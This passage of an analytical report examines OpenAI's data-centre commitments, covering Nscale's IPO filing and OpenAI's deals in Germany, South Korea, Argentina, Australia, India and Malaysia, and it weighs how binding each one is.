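Nscale filed for a listing on the New York Stock Exchange on 18 September 2026, which required it to disclose how much of its business was already operating. About 25,000 (roughly 5%) of the 461,000 GPUs in its active and signed contracts were active on 31 August. The active share of contract value was even lower. EconoTimes reported the August figures, and Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, took the other figures from an amended filing.

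| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 3% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6% |

These totals count what customers would pay over the full life of their contracts, so a low active share is normal for a young company that has just signed large deals, and the share is rising. But Nscale will earn the rest only if it raises the money, obtains the chips and finishes the buildings, and its contracts include penalties for delay. Nscale lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, and its debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion at the end of September.

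Press accounts of the filing do not name OpenAI as a customer. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) puts the contracts with Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic at up to $88.4 billion, about 85% of the August total. The remaining $15 billion covers all other customers, including ByteDance and Figure AI, a robotics company that agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). That remainder could include a small contract with OpenAI, but one for half of Narvik would be hard to overlook.

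Nscale has found plenty of other business since OpenAI stepped back. Its contract with Anthropic for capacity in West Virginia is alone worth up to $44.6 billion. Britain has gained little from this growth so far. Deutscher listed five operating Nscale facilities, all in Ireland, Norway or Portugal.

### Lower spending and the case for renting through Microsoft

OpenAI had been reducing its spending plans before it pulled back in either country. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised $1.4 trillion for infrastructure but now forecast $600 billion by 2030. According to Quartz, OpenAI gave investors the lower figure in February 2026, two months before the pause in Britain. The Decoder gave no end date for the higher figure, so if it covered more years, the real reduction is smaller than the apparent 57%.

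A sudden shortage of cash is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI completed a $122 billion fundraising round in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. The money raised would pay for only about a fifth of the $600 billion, however, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid new long-term obligations it doesn't need.

OpenAI had already promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If it had rented the Narvik chips directly from Nscale, it would have paid for them on top of that sum. By renting them through Azure, it can count the cost towards the $250 billion, which OpenAI told CNBC was a better use of its funds. Microsoft also takes on the direct contract with Nscale and much of the risk that the capacity arrives late or stands idle.

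OpenAI had also planned to rent capacity under the original plan, not to own the campus. It gave up a direct claim on about 115 MW. Microsoft now holds the lease and can offer the chips to other customers. In its April statement, Microsoft cited growing demand from "Microsoft customers" across Europe and did not mention a share for OpenAI. Neither company appears to have published how much Norwegian capacity OpenAI will use or when it will start using it.

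## Data centre plans in Asia, Latin America, Germany and Australia

OpenAI has announced plans for data centres or computing capacity in six more countries. The deals in Germany, South Korea and Argentina date from autumn 2025, and those in Australia, India and Malaysia came later. The Australian site was still in planning in August 2026. In India, OpenAI's partner has land for a campus but has not said that OpenAI will use it. OpenAI's firmest commitment to rent capacity appears to be in Malaysia, where it is an ordinary customer and the government programme has no visible role.

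| Country | Partner and date | Form of agreement | Capacity named | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | NEXTDC, December 2025 | MoU | None for OpenAI, 550 to 650 MW for the whole site | Planning works, August 2026 |
| India | Tata Consultancy Services, February 2026 | "Multi-year partnership", type of document not stated | 100 MW, with an option for 1 GW | Land secured in Hyderabad, no customer named, September 2026 |
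| Malaysia | Firmus, September 2026 | Multi-year supply agreement, text not public | None | Two sites under development, September 2026 |

### Germany, South Korea and Argentina: the deals of autumn 2025

OpenAI is a tenant in Abu Dhabi, but in the German deal it supplies models to run on another company's cloud. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced that public-sector staff would use OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud technology under German control. SAP planned to start the service in 2026 and to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 GPUs for AI work, which would run OpenAI's models for German agencies.

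On 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed agreements with South Korea's science ministry to evaluate sites outside the Seoul area, with SK Telecom to explore building a data centre, and with three Samsung companies to assess further capacity. As in Britain, none of these agreements commits anyone to build. The most specific figure announced that day was Samsung and SK Hynix's target of 900,000 silicon wafers a month for memory chips. The chips would supply Stargate worldwide, so the figure does not indicate the size of a Korean data centre.

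Later that October, Argentina's government announced a letter of intent between OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy company. The data centre project could reach 500 MW and cost up to US$25 billion, though OpenAI described it only as potential in its post.

### Australia: an MoU and a site in planning

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Australia on 4 December 2025 and called it the first OpenAI for Countries programme in the Asia-Pacific region (OpenAI, 2025). The South Korean agreements came two months earlier, so OpenAI apparently did not yet count them as part of the programme. OpenAI's main Australian partner is NEXTDC, a data centre operator listed on the Australian Securities Exchange. The two companies signed an MoU to plan, develop and operate a campus and a large GPU cluster at S7, a NEXTDC site in Eastern Creek, western Sydney. The Australian government is not a party to the MoU.

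OpenAI wrote that it "intends to be an initial offtaker with the option to scale over time". NEXTDC, a listed company with good reason not to imply revenue it hasn't secured, was more reserved with its shareholders, whom it notified twice on 5 December. The first notice, *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (NEXTDC, 2025), briefly described the MoU and promised more information "as and when appropriate". The second (NEXTDC, 2025) added details of security, cooling and timing, and linked to OpenAI's statement. Neither notice mentioned OpenAI renting capacity.

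The published figures are for the whole S7 site in Sydney, not OpenAI's share. NEXTDC had agreed to buy the land 14 months before its MoU with OpenAI. The heading of NEXTDC's *S7 Development* (2024) gave the capacity as 550 MW. Capital Brief's *NextDC confirms OpenAI partnership on $7.6b Sydney AI data centre build* put it at 650 MW, subject to further planning, and the cost of construction at about A$7.6 billion. OpenAI has not promised to pay any of that, and neither company has said who would buy the GPUs.

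In December 2025, NEXTDC expected to deliver the first phase of S7 in the second half of 2027, subject to approvals. On 27 August 2026, NEXTDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026) listed S7 under planning works. The company named six other sites where it was expanding, carrying out early works or expecting to start work by June 2027. It did not repeat or withdraw the 2027 date for S7.

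That left ten to sixteen months to finish planning, get approvals and build. Builders in Abu Dhabi have already spent about 18 months on their first phase. NEXTDC has not given the size of S7's first phase, which may be much smaller, but delivery in 2027 now looks optimistic.

S4, another NEXTDC site about 8 km away, has moved faster, and builders had laid its first slab by August. It has a signed long-term customer, whom NEXTDC does not name. S4 also had a head start, because it was already in planning when NEXTDC agreed to buy S7. Still, NEXTDC is spending mainly on capacity that customers have already contracted, so S7's lack of a contract may be one reason construction there has not begun.

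At the end of June, NEXTDC had 565 MW of contracted capacity that it was not yet billing for, counting deals disclosed in July. This figure includes only binding contracts and excludes options, letters of intent and MoUs. The agreement with OpenAI was announced as an MoU, so it is not included.

NEXTDC's *FY26 Results Presentation* (2026) groups S7 with S4 and M5, a new Melbourne site, and states that "all projects continue to secure new customer commitments". This is not good evidence of a binding contract at S7, because the results release described M5 as not yet contracted to a customer. NEXTDC does not appear to have announced a binding contract with OpenAI for S7 since.

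S7 also needs its own financing. NEXTDC had A$8.7 billion in cash and undrawn funding, including loans it completed in July. It plans to spend A$5.25 billion to A$5.75 billion in the year to June 2027, mostly on other sites. It expects to finance S4 and S7 with loans tied to those projects, and is considering a joint venture with outside investors from 2027.

Electricity rules are another uncertainty. The governments of Australia and New South Wales are considering reforms that could require data centres seeking a new grid connection or planning approval to pay network charges upfront and buy renewable power. NEXTDC told investors that its operating sites and order book would be unaffected, but S7 is not operating and does not appear to be in the order book.

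### India: 100 MW promised, and a campus without a named customer

On 19 February 2026, the information technology company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) announced a partnership between OpenAI and the Tata Group, TCS's parent, covering data centres, software and training in India. OpenAI and HyperVault, a TCS unit set up in 2025, "agreed to a multi-year partnership to develop AI infrastructure in India". TCS would develop 100 MW in the first phase, "with an option to scale to 1 GW", but the plan has no confirmed site.

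TCS did not call the document a contract or an MoU, and gave no location, price or completion date. It also did not say who holds the option for another 900 MW. If OpenAI holds it, OpenAI can ask for the extra capacity but does not have to take it. If TCS holds it, the extra capacity may depend on whether TCS wants to build it.

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business* reported that OpenAI would be HyperVault's first customer and that the project was part of Stargate. In its release, TCS mentioned neither point and described OpenAI as a partner in developing infrastructure. Unlike a customer, such a partner may have promised only to help plan capacity, not to pay for it.

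On 5 September 2026, TCS announced that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to 700 billion rupees there. The agreement with the state government of Telangana is a memorandum of understanding (MoU), according to Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026).

TCS did not name OpenAI in connection with this site, although the maximum capacity matches the option in the February deal and TCS plans to serve "frontier AI companies". A Telangana minister traced the project to a conversation at Davos in January between the state's chief minister and the chairman of Tata's holding company, a month before the OpenAI announcement.

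OpenAI may still use the Hyderabad campus. HyperVault's overall target is given only as more than 1 GW, so if OpenAI eventually took a full gigawatt, much of it would probably have to be there. The first 100 MW could be elsewhere. TCS intends to build the campus in phases as customers request capacity, so 1 GW is an upper limit with no set timetable. The September announcement covered land and investment plans but did not report that construction had started.

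### Malaysia: a supply deal outside the programme

Firmus, a Sydney company that began as a bitcoin miner in 2019, now rents out Nvidia GPUs. On 8 September 2026, it announced that OpenAI would take dedicated computing capacity at two Firmus sites in Malaysia (Firmus, 2026). Firmus plans to equip them with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI systems. It did not give the capacity in megawatts or a separate opening date for either site.

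This arrangement is closer to an offtake agreement than a lease, because OpenAI would buy computing on machines that Firmus installs and runs. The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI firm Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre* (2026) and w.media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026) both reported a signed, multi-year deal. W.media added that the financial terms were not public.

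The deal is probably binding, but no public document confirms this. Firmus included it in a total of more than 900 MW of "contracted capacity". *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company generally uses take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. However, Firmus wrote that OpenAI "will contract" the capacity, which could mean that some of the contracts had not yet been signed.

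A prospectus might have clarified this, as Firmus was preparing to sell shares in Australia. TNW's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company’s Malaysian data centres* noted that the OpenAI announcement came shortly before planned investor meetings. TNW saw nothing improper in the timing, but having a famous customer clearly helped the sales pitch. Cheng (2026), in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk*, reported on 9 October that the company had withdrawn its listing application.

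The available figures do not show OpenAI's commitment separately. Sean wrote that Firmus reportedly claimed US$72.8 billion of future contracts in its offer document, while the directors' letter in its annual accounts gave a figure of US$19.4 billion from big technology firms. The accounts cover the year to June 2026, so later deals, including OpenAI's, might explain part of the gap.

The size of the Malaysian sites is also unclear, but other figures suggest an upper limit. Sean counted five planned projects with a combined capacity of about 865 MW, including one of 84 MW in Tasmania. TNW gave 360 MW for another, on the Indonesian island of Batam. If those sizes are still correct, about 420 MW remains for the two Malaysian sites and one other project, though OpenAI's share could be much smaller.

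Even a binding contract with OpenAI would not guarantee that Firmus delivers the Malaysian capacity on time. Firmus had about 46 MW running in November, all of it in Melbourne and Singapore, which is about 5% of its running and planned capacity combined. In September it aimed to have its five unfinished sites ready within 24 months, but it must pay for chips before its customers start paying for computing. Its revenue in the year to June was US$50.8 million, while for Batam alone it had committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips, with up to US$550 million in advance payments due by December. The share sale was meant to help pay for servers, and Firmus is now looking for private funding.

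There is no good reason to count Malaysia as part of OpenAI for Countries. Firmus mentioned neither the programme nor the Malaysian government. Sachin Katti, who oversees computing strategy at OpenAI, said the data centres would serve demand for its products "across the region and around the world", rather than Malaysia's public services or its control over data. The only public benefit Firmus announced alongside the deal was a proposed Australian scheme to give researchers access to AI.

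The Australian MoU, like the Firmus deal, is between two companies, so a government signature can't be the only test of whether a deal belongs to the programme. But OpenAI explicitly placed the MoU in the programme and presented S7 as capacity for Australian government and other sensitive work. It made no similar offer to Malaysia. Including the Firmus deal in the programme's total would count capacity that OpenAI is buying for its general business as the result of government partnerships.
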